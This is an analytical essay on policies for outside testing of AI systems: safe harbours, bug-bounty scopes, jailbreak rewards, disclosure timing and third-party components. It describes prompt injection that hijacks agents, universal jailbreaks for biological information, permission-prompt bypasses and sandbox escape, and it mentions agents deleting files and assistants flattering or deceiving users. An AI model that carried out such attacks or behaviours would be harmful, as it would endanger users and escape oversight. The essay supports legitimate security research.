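Some governments could make such testing legal. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that the most effective step would be for Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour. The Justice Department could also issue a letter promising not to prosecute, but a later administration could withdraw it. Arkansas law has an exception for adversarial testing, but it doesn't protect anyone from stricter federal law. CNA's *There's one easy solution to the AI porn problem*, a commentary on the January 2026 scandal over sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, argues that current US law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

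Britain has chosen to license testers. The law now lets the Secretary of State permit organisations to test, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the measures against child sexual abuse material. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes a "technology testing defence" for people the Secretary of State has authorised, which also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees and withdraw it, and may create a criminal offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions.

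A safe harbour for this testing might attract offenders who pose as safety workers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting it to a company's employees and contractors. That would make misuse harder but leave out independent researchers. I think excluding them is reasonable here, because an impostor would be producing abuse material, and a provider can hire outside experts as contractors.

### Dangerous information

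A model's correct answer about how to make a biological or chemical weapon is dangerous in the wrong hands, even when the tester is legally allowed to obtain it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists the creation of information that enables misuse among the risks of red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its flaws.

Under the rule of least exploitation, the tester would stop as soon as the model starts to comply. But the model's answer may still be wrong, and the provider will want to know whether the model's instructions would work. Somebody must then get more of the answer and show it to an expert. It is safer if the tester supplies only the method and the provider does this with its own specialists.

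Publishing findings about AI systems is harder to coordinate than publishing ordinary software flaws. Once a shop has fixed a flaw in its invoice system, a description of the flaw can do little harm to the shop, but instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the provider has blocked the jailbreak that produced them. A 90-day delay is therefore suitable for disclosing that a jailbreak existed, and perhaps the method, but not the output. Longpre and colleagues quote a sensible 2024 rule from Cohere, a company that sells language models. It allowed adversarial attacks, but testers had to report forbidden outputs immediately and use them only to document the attack.

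Providers do want to hear about these flaws. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, cite an Anthropic bounty for jailbreaks that work across many requests in areas such as biological and chemical weapons. Yet they found that companies' general policies didn't let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess threats to US national security. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) quotes an OpenAI term that forbids using its services for national security purposes without the company's approval. A researcher without an invitation may well study something safer. Longpre and colleagues describe people they know who have an incentive to investigate harmless prompts rather than the most dangerous ones.

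### Large numbers of queries

Anthropic's disclosure policy bans tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic". This rule makes sense for a website, but research on a model's behaviour often needs many requests.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an assistant recommends a job candidate less often when the name on the application suggests a particular ethnic group. If the true recommendation rates are 50% for one name and 45% for the other, she needs about 1,565 answers for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Testing one pair of names for one job therefore takes over 3,100 queries.

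A large provider could easily handle this traffic if it were spread over a few days. The obstacle is more often an automatic limit on how many requests an account may send. Klyman and colleagues count such limits among the technical measures that hinder independent evaluation, and want providers to protect vetted researchers from them. Providers have another reason to be wary of systematic querying, because a competitor could use the answers to train a copy of the model. Thousands of similar questions from one account might be either a bias study or the start of a copy, and the provider may not be able to tell which from the traffic alone.

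A specific number would help more than a word like "substantial". A provider could publish a daily testing limit below which testers need no permission, and raise it for researchers who explain their study design.

### Studies that embarrass the provider

Research on bias or copyright may need no unusual methods and put nobody at risk, but it can still hurt the provider's finances and reputation. The best-documented case in the paper by Longpre and colleagues involves Midjourney, a company that sells an image generator. The artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus showed that the generator had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Southen is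 a co-author of the paper, so its description of the case isn't neutral.

Midjourney warned users in its terms that if they knowingly infringed copyright at the company's expense, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued for dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

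Neither definition of good faith clearly protects this work. A copied film character may well be an "unintended outcome", and documenting it harms no member of the public. But the results also have to serve mainly "security or safety", and a newspaper preparing a lawsuit is trying to protect its copyright. Bias research has a better claim to protection because discrimination harms people, though those people may not be the system's users. In 2023, one researcher petitioned for an exemption from US copyright law that would let people investigate bias in generative AI, which suggests at least some in the field doubted that existing protections covered them.

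Ordinary social science can also conflict with a provider's terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* notes that Anthropic restricts inferring people's emotions and using deceptive techniques, although psychology experiments often deceive their participants. Terms also differ between companies, so a study that compares models from several companies has to comply with several sets of rules.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to limit research on the grounds that it may be against the company's interests. HackerOne's statement contains no such promise. Adding one would protect studies like Southen's more than refining "unintended outcome" any further, because it addresses the provider's motive for shutting them down.

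### Who decides whether a tester acted in good faith?

In these borderline cases, it matters who interprets the rules. Anthropic reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester is acting in good faith, but says it will generally presume good faith in people who follow its policy. A provider has some reason to want to make the final decision, since it holds the logs and may have to act within minutes to stop an attack.

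But a company can act quickly to stop an attack without having the sole right to decide afterwards whether the tester deserves protection. Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that protection doesn't depend solely on the company's discretion. They worry that a company could use this discretion to deter research it dislikes. A tester whose findings would embarrass the company would have to rely on that same company for protection.

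HackerOne wants the company and the researcher to agree on whether the conduct was in good faith, and to look to common best practice if they can't. This is fairer, but it doesn't say who decides if they still disagree. It also works better for ordinary security testing, where decades of practice have established what testers do. In AI research, Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that people had very different ideas about which kinds of testing were acceptable, when to notify the company and whether to publish the prompts. A company and a researcher who disagree about a jailbreak study could each point to respectable researchers whose practice supports their position.

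Longpre and colleagues would judge a tester's conduct after the fact, by whether she followed the law and the disclosure rules, and she might have to justify it in court. The company would no longer make the final decision, and her protection would depend on what she did rather than who she is. But she would have less certainty beforehand, and the prospect of winning may be little comfort to a researcher who can't afford a lawyer. Anthropic, IBM and HackerOne all invite testers to ask first if they are unsure whether something is allowed. A written answer from the company would be useful, particularly if the policy makes that answer binding.

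### Two safe harbours, and the problem of impostors

Longpre and colleagues propose two separate promises because a researcher can lose her work without going to court. Under the legal safe harbour, the company would make the usual promises for ordinary software, waive conflicting terms, and make no claim under the part of US copyright law that forbids bypassing technical locks. HackerOne's statement now contains much the same promises for companies to adopt.

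The technical safe harbour covers researchers' accounts. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise them, offer an independently reviewed access programme, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore wrongly suspended accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers can't judge how many were unjustified. HackerOne's statement contains no commitment to keep accounts open, so a company could adopt it and still lock a researcher out.

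The obvious objection to both is that people who want to misuse a model would pose as researchers. Someone who wants help with malware could claim to be testing whether the model will provide it.

I find the reply from Longpre and colleagues convincing for the legal safe harbour. The promise covers only people who obey the law, avoid harm and report what they find, so an impostor who claims to be a researcher but doesn't meet these conditions can still be sued.

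The same reply is weaker for the technical safe harbour. If a provider leaves an account open and the user obtains working malware, deciding a month later that he was no researcher doesn't undo the harm. Longpre and colleagues accept that somebody may have to review researchers in advance, or at least when a suspension occurs, and they sketch a procedure:

1. Before starting, the researcher registers her name, account key, institution, research aims, timeline and the sensitive topics she will test.
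2. If the provider's systems flag an account with no registration, the provider can suspend it as usual.
3. If there is a registration, the provider checks that the institution is a recognised one, that the flagged requests match the plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules.
4. If the provider still has concerns, it can suspend the account and contact her institution or supervisor. She can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

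An impostor would then need a plausible plan and an institution willing to vouch for him, which should stop most casual misusers but not necessarily a malicious insider at a real university. Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities and nonprofits approve researchers themselves and take responsibility for misuse of the access keys they hand out. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.

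This would be more open than letting the provider choose its own testers. OpenAI, for instance, selects the members of its red-teaming network from applicants and decides when to call on them. Johnson notes that some may take part for as little as five to ten hours a year.

The check in step 3 disadvantages people without an institution. Southen, who worked as an independent artist, might have failed it, even though his case is the paper's main example of why researchers need protection. Providers could reduce this problem by also accepting a record of careful earlier reports, and by asking for registration only when the research involves dangerous topics or very large numbers of queries. Under that rule, a study of copied film characters would not need registration.

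## Which flaws do providers let outsiders look for, and what does a wider scope cost?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all pay outsiders who find ordinary security vulnerabilities. None of them pays the general public for ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its provider's rules forbid. The companies differ more on flaws such as a web page that makes an assistant leak its user's email, and on how they handle reports that don't qualify.

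### The rules side by side

OpenAI runs a public security programme, whose rules are on the bounty platform Bugcrowd, and in March 2026 it added a public Safety Bug Bounty for some harms that involve no break-in. In May, Anthropic closed its older disclosure programme and, the same day, published new rules for its public bounty on HackerOne, where it now directs reports (Anthropic, 2026). Google has had a separate programme for AI flaws since October 2025, when *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced it. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* covers the consumer versions of its Copilot assistant.

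The table also includes 0DIN, a bounty programme that pays for flaws in other companies' models, including Amazon's and Anthropic's. It pays for jailbreaks that the providers' public programmes exclude, but a payment from 0DIN doesn't in itself mean that Amazon or Anthropic permitted the testing.

| Flaw | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid | $15,000 for extracting a model's weights |
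| Prompt injection | Paid if it hijacks someone's agent or leaks their data at least half the time | Not named | Paid if it leads to listed harms, such as changing a victim's account | Paid if it harms another user's security | $5,000 for planting harmful or misleading data |
| Harmful agent actions | Paid if the harm is plausible and material | Some, such as bypassing the permission prompt in Claude Code | Paid if an attack causes them | Paid if an attacker acts with another user's privileges | $2,500 for using a model's tools to escape its sandbox |
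| Jailbreaks | Excluded, except in private bounties | Excluded, except in a private bounty | Excluded | Unpaid | $500 to $1,000 |
| Other behavioural flaws | Case by case | Excluded | Excluded | Unpaid, but Microsoft may investigate | $100 for revealing a system prompt |
| What happens to excluded work | Unpaid; goes to a web form; safe harbour applies | Unpaid; goes to an email address; safe harbour unclear | Unpaid; goes to the product's feedback button | Unpaid; goes to the usual portal as "AI derived harm" | Depends on the model |

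Google probably pays for the consequences of prompt injection and not for the technique itself. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection among the exclusions. But it also reports that Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive data or persistently manipulate the victim's AI environment, and an attacker could do all three by prompt injection. Google's earlier *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered an injection that the victim couldn't see and that changed their account, but not a jailbreak in the tester's own session.

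Microsoft also grades flaws by their consequences. It rates a prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to "important". But the listed award for a critical prompt injection goes up to $8,000, compared with $30,000 for critical code injection.

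If the marigold sentence from Wren's test had worked on all four companies' assistants, OpenAI would probably reject the report, because a stray word is neither a leak nor a material harm. Microsoft probably wouldn't pay either. Google might pay, because the sentence left a lasting note in the assistant's memory. Anthropic's decision would depend on whether its staff saw a flaw in the software or an issue with the model's responses.

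A tester who wants to be paid therefore has reason to use a more harmful sentence, such as one that makes the assistant forward a private email. She can do this safely if she owns both mailboxes. But the payment rules reward her for demonstrating more damage, while the usual conduct rules forbid exploiting a flaw further than necessary. A provider could resolve this conflict by stating what proof of harm it needs.

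### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

OpenAI created its safety programme for problems that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" without meeting the criteria for a security vulnerability. Staff from the safety and security programmes sort reports together and can move them between the two, so a report sent to the wrong programme shouldn't be lost.

Much of the programme concerns agents. The main case is an attacker's text that reliably takes over someone else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI also accepts reports that one of its agents has performed a disallowed action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or some other action that could plausibly cause material harm. That last category doesn't require an attacker, so OpenAI might pay for a report that an agent deleted a user's files after misreading an ordinary request. A security programme would probably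 reject the same report. Anyone testing MCP risks must follow the terms of any third parties.

The rest of the programme protects OpenAI as well as its users. It covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans or controls on automated use. Reports of flaws that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions belong in the security programme.

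OpenAI accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. This reduces the work its staff must do to reproduce a flaw. If a flaw appears with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it, staff need 5 attempts if the flaw works half the time, 14 if it works a fifth of the time, and 299 if it works once in a hundred.

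But an attacker might plant an instruction where 1,000 agents will read it. If it works one time in five, the attacker takes over about 200 of them. If OpenAI lowered the threshold to 20%, its staff would need nine more attempts to see each such flaw once, and software could make those attempts. Confirming the exact rate would take longer, but OpenAI doesn't need that rate to know it has a problem. A threshold of 1% would be much harder to justify.

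OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme, giving as examples those that produce only rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. The extent of this exclusion isn't entirely clear. OpenAI may pay for unlisted flaws that lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", and it excludes general bypasses of its content rules only if they have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. A tester could reasonably think a serious jailbreak qualifies, but OpenAI has also said without qualification that jailbreaks are out of scope.

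### Paying selected people for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, mainly those that reveal dangerous biological information, but they pay only testers they have accepted. Both want universal jailbreaks, which work across many different requests.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary biology bounty into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants must give their name, affiliation and experience, already have a ChatGPT account, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. To win, a tester must find a jailbreak that defeats a biosafety challenge OpenAI defined in advance. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from the scope after 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6, and promised to tell the programme's researchers about later changes.

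Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000, compared with up to $25,000 in the 2025 round run with HackerOne and up to $15,000 in 2024. Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful biological questions and grades the answers they extract for detail and accuracy. It also gives them free access to a copy of its latest model with the same filters, which they may use only for authorised red-teaming.

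Nobody can specify everything a model should do, but a provider can list questions the model should never answer. Staff can then check whether a tester got answers to them. So a jailbreak bounty is workable if the provider defines success beforehand, but it will only find failures that the provider already had in mind.

In return for this access, Anthropic's participants may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Under Anthropic's public bounty, by contrast, researchers are free to report similar flaws to other companies. Google states its principle as "we buy bugs, not silence" in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. There is a good case for keeping a biological weapons jailbreak from the public, but a weaker one for requiring testers to get consent before they warn another provider whose model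 has the same weakness.

### Does Anthropic's safe harbour cover jailbreaks?

The disclosure policy on Anthropic's website leaves it unclear whether researchers without an invitation may try to jailbreak its Claude models. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", but directly below the list of exclusions, Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks with enough detail for its staff to replicate them. Researchers can hardly supply that detail without doing the adversarial testing that the policy excludes.

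The list doesn't show whether the excluded work is forbidden. It includes denial-of-service attacks, which Anthropic bans elsewhere in the policy, but also missing security settings on cookies, which anyone can notice without doing harm. Red-teaming might be as unwelcome as a denial-of-service attack, or this programme might just not handle it.

Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 are clearer than its older policy. The listed flaws are now "excluded from rewards", and red-teaming is no longer on the list. A separate passage puts jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations out of scope "for this program" and gives an email address for reporting them. This looks more like redirection than a ban. But the older policy was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, so a careful researcher would have found both.

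Neither text makes clear whether the safe harbour covers jailbreaking. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith efforts to "research and disclose vulnerabilities" in line with its policy. A researcher could argue that Anthropic invited her work in that policy, and that none of the policy's conduct rules forbids jailbreaking as such. But in the bounty rules, Anthropic says the programme is about vulnerabilities in "infrastructure and code", and calls jailbreaks "issues". It also requires testers to have the "sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability, and it alone decides whether they acted in good faith.

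Read strictly, the promise probably doesn't cover jailbreaks, though it would be strange for Anthropic to sue someone for accepting its invitation. Anthropic also doesn't promise to keep the researcher's account open. HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research would help, but in May 2026 its entry in the record of Anthropic's bounty was blank.

In its security rules as they stood in November 2025, OpenAI put jailbreaks "strictly out of scope", paid nothing for them and banned reports of them through Bugcrowd. But in one sentence of the same rules, it promised safe harbour for research on model issues that followed the policy. Anthropic could make the same promise without paying for any more reports.

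### What has changed since 2024

A 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues surveyed seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several had bug bounties or safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Most of the companies' terms of service prohibited the techniques that safety researchers use, including jailbreaks. After reading a draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model safety.

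It was also hard to find out how the companies enforced their terms. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

The paper describes several ways this deterred research. Many researchers waited for someone else to test a system, then copied what that person had got away with. Some shared sensitive findings only with close contacts, so other people couldn't check or use them. There was a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its access programmes. Research also concentrated on Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download and test them without risking an account suspension.

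This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues and, as they acknowledge, leaves out people who were deterred from doing the research at all. It is good evidence that some researchers changed their plans, but it can't show how much research was never done.

Some of the gaps have since narrowed. OpenAI now pays for reports of some harms that aren't security vulnerabilities, and Google has gathered its rules for AI flaws into one programme. Anthropic used to invite testers for single rounds and now accepts applications all year. But jailbreaks remain outside the public reward programmes of all four large providers, and Anthropic still decides alone whether a tester acted in good faith.

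### Which flaws should stay secret until there is a fix?

Evaluators also have to decide whom to tell about a flaw and when. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, divides flaws into two categories for this purpose in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026).

Transluce counts a flaw as a security vulnerability only if it is reproducible, clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable. The flaw must also give malicious actors meaningful help in causing concrete harm soon, and have a feasible, specific technical fix. Transluce's category includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, so it is wider than the usual idea of a security vulnerability, which involves unauthorized access.

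Transluce generally tells the developer about such a flaw first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw.

Behavioural flaws include most other problems with how a model acts, such as flattery, deception, hate speech and poor responses to users with mental health problems. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to apply it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

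This difference makes sense. Secrecy about a security vulnerability keeps it from attackers while the developer works on a fix. But an assistant that encourages a user's delusions does harm without any attacker, so delaying disclosure mostly protects the developer from bad publicity. If the flaw becomes public, people can choose a safer product.

Universal jailbreaks don't fit neatly into the security category, though, because Transluce requires a specific and feasible fix, and Google has suggested that a model may have infinitely many possible jailbreaks and that preventing them all may be infeasible. A developer can block one technique, but a small variation may still work for the next tester. Transluce presumably counts blocking the reported technique as a fix, which is reasonable if the alternative is to publish a working method for extracting weapons information.

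Transluce may also withhold advance notice of a flaw from developers that have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have repeatedly retaliated against researchers. A provider that refuses to protect testers therefore risks learning about a flaw only when the public does.

### What providers save with a narrow scope

Google has given the most detailed reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of scope. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, which makes the harm to users hard to judge. Google normally pays the first person to report a flaw, but it's hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And since there may be endless variations, Google could keep paying for reports without making the model much safer.

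Reproducing the flaw also takes a lot of work. Google found that even a clear report with a screen recording sometimes wasn't enough to reproduce it. When an attempt failed, staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the flaw appeared only once in a hundred tries.

In its first year of paying people to find flaws in generative AI, Google excluded jailbreaks and received more than 140 reports. About one in six led a product team to make changes, close to the rate in its other programmes. So AI reports don't have to be worse than ordinary ones when the scope is narrow, but this result can't show what would have happened with a wider scope.

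A company of Google's size can afford the rewards. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts payments for AI flaws at $890,000, about 5% of Google's bounties that year. Staff time is probably the greater constraint. If checking a report takes an hour and one report in six leads to a fix, each fix takes six hours of checking. If only one in 50 does, each fix takes 50 hours, and a genuine report may wait behind dozens of worthless ones.

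A narrow scope also directs reports to people who can act on them. OpenAI argues that model safety issues aren't "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Kotsovinos and Flynn prefer the feedback button in Google's products because it records the model version and the context, which outsiders often can't see. The button works well for reporting a single bad answer, but much less well for a bias study, where the problem shows only across thousands of answers.

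### What a narrow scope misses

Google's reasons are mostly reasons not to pay for jailbreaks. The first-reporter rule, for instance, is irrelevant to whether someone may look for one. Google seems to accept this, because its generative AI use policy makes an exception for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work. Under that exception, journalists and academics can report flaws through the feedback button.

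The argument that jailbreaks stay in one person's session also does not cover every case. It holds when a user gets a chatbot to insult him, but instructions for a weapon can harm people who have never used the product, and a chatbot that encourages self-harm can harm the user. Rules based on whether an attacker reached another person's account would miss both harms.

Hiring bias is another example. An assistant that ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower gives nobody access to anything. At OpenAI, a tester would have to show direct harm to users and a discrete fix, which is difficult for a pattern spread across thousands of answers. At Microsoft, the tester could report it under "fairness", one of ten kinds of content problem it accepts reports about. Microsoft doesn't rate the severity of these problems or pay for reports of them under the Copilot bounty. It lists an eleventh kind,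 child sexual abuse material, but its security team can't accept those reports and sends people elsewhere.

Microsoft's arrangement is a sensible compromise. Staff still have to read the reports, and nobody is obliged to fix the problems they describe. But testers know where to send unusual findings, and Microsoft can learn about harms it didn't think to put on its reward list.

It is less certain how much more research a wider scope would attract. The 2024 paper gives good reasons to expect some increase, but money, model access and account suspensions also matter to researchers. Counts of reports and fixes from OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty would be better evidence than impressions.

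### The flood of automated reports in 2026

The burden of sorting reports became much more visible in 2026. In January the open-source project curl ended its bounty after receiving many unreliable reports, some of them generated with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) noted in May that the Internet Bug Bounty, which serves many projects, had also paused submissions. In July GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a surge in AI-generated reports, according to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026).

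Google complained in March about invented bugs and trivial findings (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, which covers software such as the programming language Go. Google said "the vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It still considers reports submitted before 1 October, may accept some others through its cloud programme, and has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

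These programmes struggled with reports written by AI, mostly about ordinary software, rather than with too many reports about AI systems. Google's pause applies to reports of flaws in code, and its AI programme has separate rules, so the pause is not proof that a bounty for jailbreaks would collapse.

Providers have some reason to be cautious about a wide scope, because anyone can produce a strange chatbot transcript in a few minutes without knowing how to code, and a program can produce thousands. Reviewers may have to try repeatedly to reproduce each one and judge whether the output is harmful. A wide scope that came with a payment for every report would probably attract a flood of them.

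Providers, however, have a way to check chatbot reports that maintainers of open-source code lack. Microsoft asks testers to include a conversation ID, which should let staff look up what the assistant wrote and easily reject an invented conversation. Software could also rerun the prompt 25 times at little cost. Judging whether the output matters is harder to automate.

Google and Anthropic have responded differently to the flood of reports. In May, Google raised its top reward to $1.5 million for an especially difficult attack on its Pixel phones and prioritized flaws that automated tools struggle to find, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026). Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close theoretical reports written by AI. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, there are 15 times as many duplicate reports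 as in 2023, and reports are three times as long. Google will now automatically publish most reports that earn $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after the fix, so that people and AI agents can learn from valid ones.

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November. The midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and high-quality reports earn a bonus, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). The increase shows that a provider facing a flood of reports can pay more for good ones instead of closing its programme, although Clubic notes that OpenAI doesn't present it as a response to the flood. OpenAI also has engineers who use its own models to reproduce flaws, which a small open-source project may not be able to afford.

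None of this requires a provider to withdraw permission to test. The educational organisation CodeAI has paused its paid bounty but kept its disclosure programme open, so researchers may continue good-faith testing of the listed systems and email their findings. An AI provider could do the same for jailbreaks, giving permission and a safe harbour to everyone who follows the conduct rules but paying only for the kinds of report its staff have time to check.

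## Who can permit testing of parts that belong to someone else?

An AI provider can authorise testing only of what it owns or controls. Other companies own some parts of its product, so a provider could allow outsiders to look for every kind of flaw and still leave them without permission to test much of the product. If the provider promises not to sue, it gives up only its own right to object. The company that runs a connected mailbox or task board has a separate right to object, which the provider can't waive.

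### How companies word the limit

A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research makes a promise that covers systems "owned or controlled by us". It also states that it can't authorise research on other companies' AI systems and that its promise doesn't bind those companies. A rented server can count as "controlled" because the company runs it without owning it. A licensed model fits the word less clearly, because the company usually controls the instructions it gives the model but nothing inside it.

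Anthropic's disclosure policy covers its own domain and subdomains, but excludes any system that a contractor or service provider owns, operates or controls, "even where under an Anthropic domain". The shoe shop's tester could tell from a domain name whether she was allowed to test it, but someone testing Anthropic's systems may have no way to see that the system behind an Anthropic address belongs to a supplier. Anthropic tells testers to follow the other company's disclosure rules, but they can do that only if they know which company it is. A list of the excluded subdomains would help, though it would also show attackers which suppliers Anthropic uses.

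Under OpenAI's rule that MCP testing must comply with third parties' terms of service, a tester may not need special permission from a third party if she uses its service as any customer could. People use task boards to store lists of jobs, so the marigold test may well have complied with the task-board company's terms. Sending malformed requests to the board's server to see whether it leaks other customers' tasks probably would not comply. But she has to read the terms of every service her test might reach, and an agent may choose some of those services during the test.

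GitHub's legal safe harbour has more detailed terms for reports that turn out to involve another company. GitHub promises not to give that company the researcher's name or contact details without her written permission. It may pass on the technical content, but only after telling her and getting the other company's written commitment not to sue her or contact law enforcement over the report. GitHub still doesn't authorise tests of the other company's systems or offer to defend her, and it warns that a court could order it to share information. If someone takes legal action against her and she has followed the rules, GitHub will make it known that she did.

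This protects the researcher well, but it can delay the warning because the affected company has to give up its legal claims before it sees the report. A cautious lawyer may refuse, and GitHub's promise, read literally, would then prevent GitHub from sharing the report at all. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a quicker process in *Vulnerability Reporting*. It notifies the owner of an affected product and withholds the researcher's identity unless she agrees to share it, but it doesn't promise to obtain a commitment first. This puts her at greater legal risk, because the owner may be able to find her account in its own server records.

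### A shop that licenses its model

Suppose the shoe shop adds a sales assistant to its website. It licenses the model from an AI company, writes the system prompt, and lets the assistant read customer reviews and issue refunds of up to £50. The shop then invites outsiders to test the assistant. They might find any of these flaws:

| Where the flaw lies | Example | Who must consent to a test on the shop's website | Who can fix it |
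|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's settings | The shop put a staff discount code in the system prompt, and the assistant reveals it | The shop and the AI company | The shop |
| The model | A certain string of characters makes the model ignore its instructions, whichever company deploys it | The shop and the AI company | The AI company |
| The two together | The model obeys a sentence hidden in a review, and the shop lets it issue refunds without approval | The shop and the AI company | Either could reduce the harm |

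The third column is the same in every row because every message goes from the shop's website to the AI company's servers and back. A tester can often tell beforehand which systems her messages will reach, but not which part will fail. So it makes sense to base permission on the systems a test reaches, and to use the flaw's location only to decide who should receive the report.

The AI company may already have consented, either through a contract that lets customers test their own products or through a public policy that allows this kind of research. If it hasn't, the shop can still invite testing and waive its own terms, but the AI company's usage rules apply to every message. The AI company might also have a copyright claim against someone who bypasses its safeguards, because a 2024 US ruling did not grant the full exemption sought for AI research, as HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI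 Researchers* explains.

The shop is taking a risk too. The tester's messages probably reach the AI company under the shop's access key, so an automatic check for misuse would flag the shop. If a series of attacks succeeded, the shop could then lose its assistant. Before inviting anyone, the shop should ask the AI company for written permission and a separate access key for testing only.

To find where the flaw lies, a tester can open her own account with the AI company, if its policy allows the test, and send the same input to the model without the shop's settings. If the attack works there too, the model alone is enough to cause it. A failure is less conclusive, because the shop's settings may be necessary, the AI company may be offering her a different version of the model, or the attack may have failed by chance. Even if she gets no successes in 25 independent runs, the true success rate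 could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence.

If the AI company doesn't allow the comparison, she should stop once she has shown the flaw and send the report to the shop. The shop can find the cause much more easily, because it can read its own system prompt, switch off refunds or reviews one at a time, and contact the AI company as a paying customer. Its policy should say that it will look for the cause, and that a tester who stayed within the rules keeps her protection even if the flaw turns out to be in the model. That promise binds only the shop, but it removes one reason for her to keep quiet.

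### How cloud hosts let customers test

Cloud hosts have dealt with a similar problem for years. They rent computing to many customers at once, and each customer wants to test its own software without disturbing the others. The three largest hosts let customers do this without asking first, within limits:

| Host | Approval needed? | What the customer may test | Examples of what stays off limits |
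|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Not for listed services | Its own accounts and resources | Other customers' resources |
| Microsoft Azure | No, since June 2017 | Resources it owns | Other customers' systems; any test that simulates flooding a service with traffic, except through approved partners |
| Google Cloud | No | Its own projects | Other customers' applications |

An outsider can test one company's software on another company's computers with permission from both the customer and the host, which cover different things. An outside tester working on a customer's Azure systems needs that customer's explicit written authorisation, which Microsoft doesn't grant on the customer's behalf. Microsoft advises keeping the document at hand because Azure's automatic abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate tests. AWS warns that one customer's permission covers only that customer's accounts and resources.

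Neither permission necessarily covers services that somebody else runs. Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* gives the example of Cloud Dataprep, which is sold through Google Cloud but operated and secured by an outside company, Trifacta. A customer can find such a service in the same menu as Google's own, much as a user can find a third-party connector in an AI assistant.

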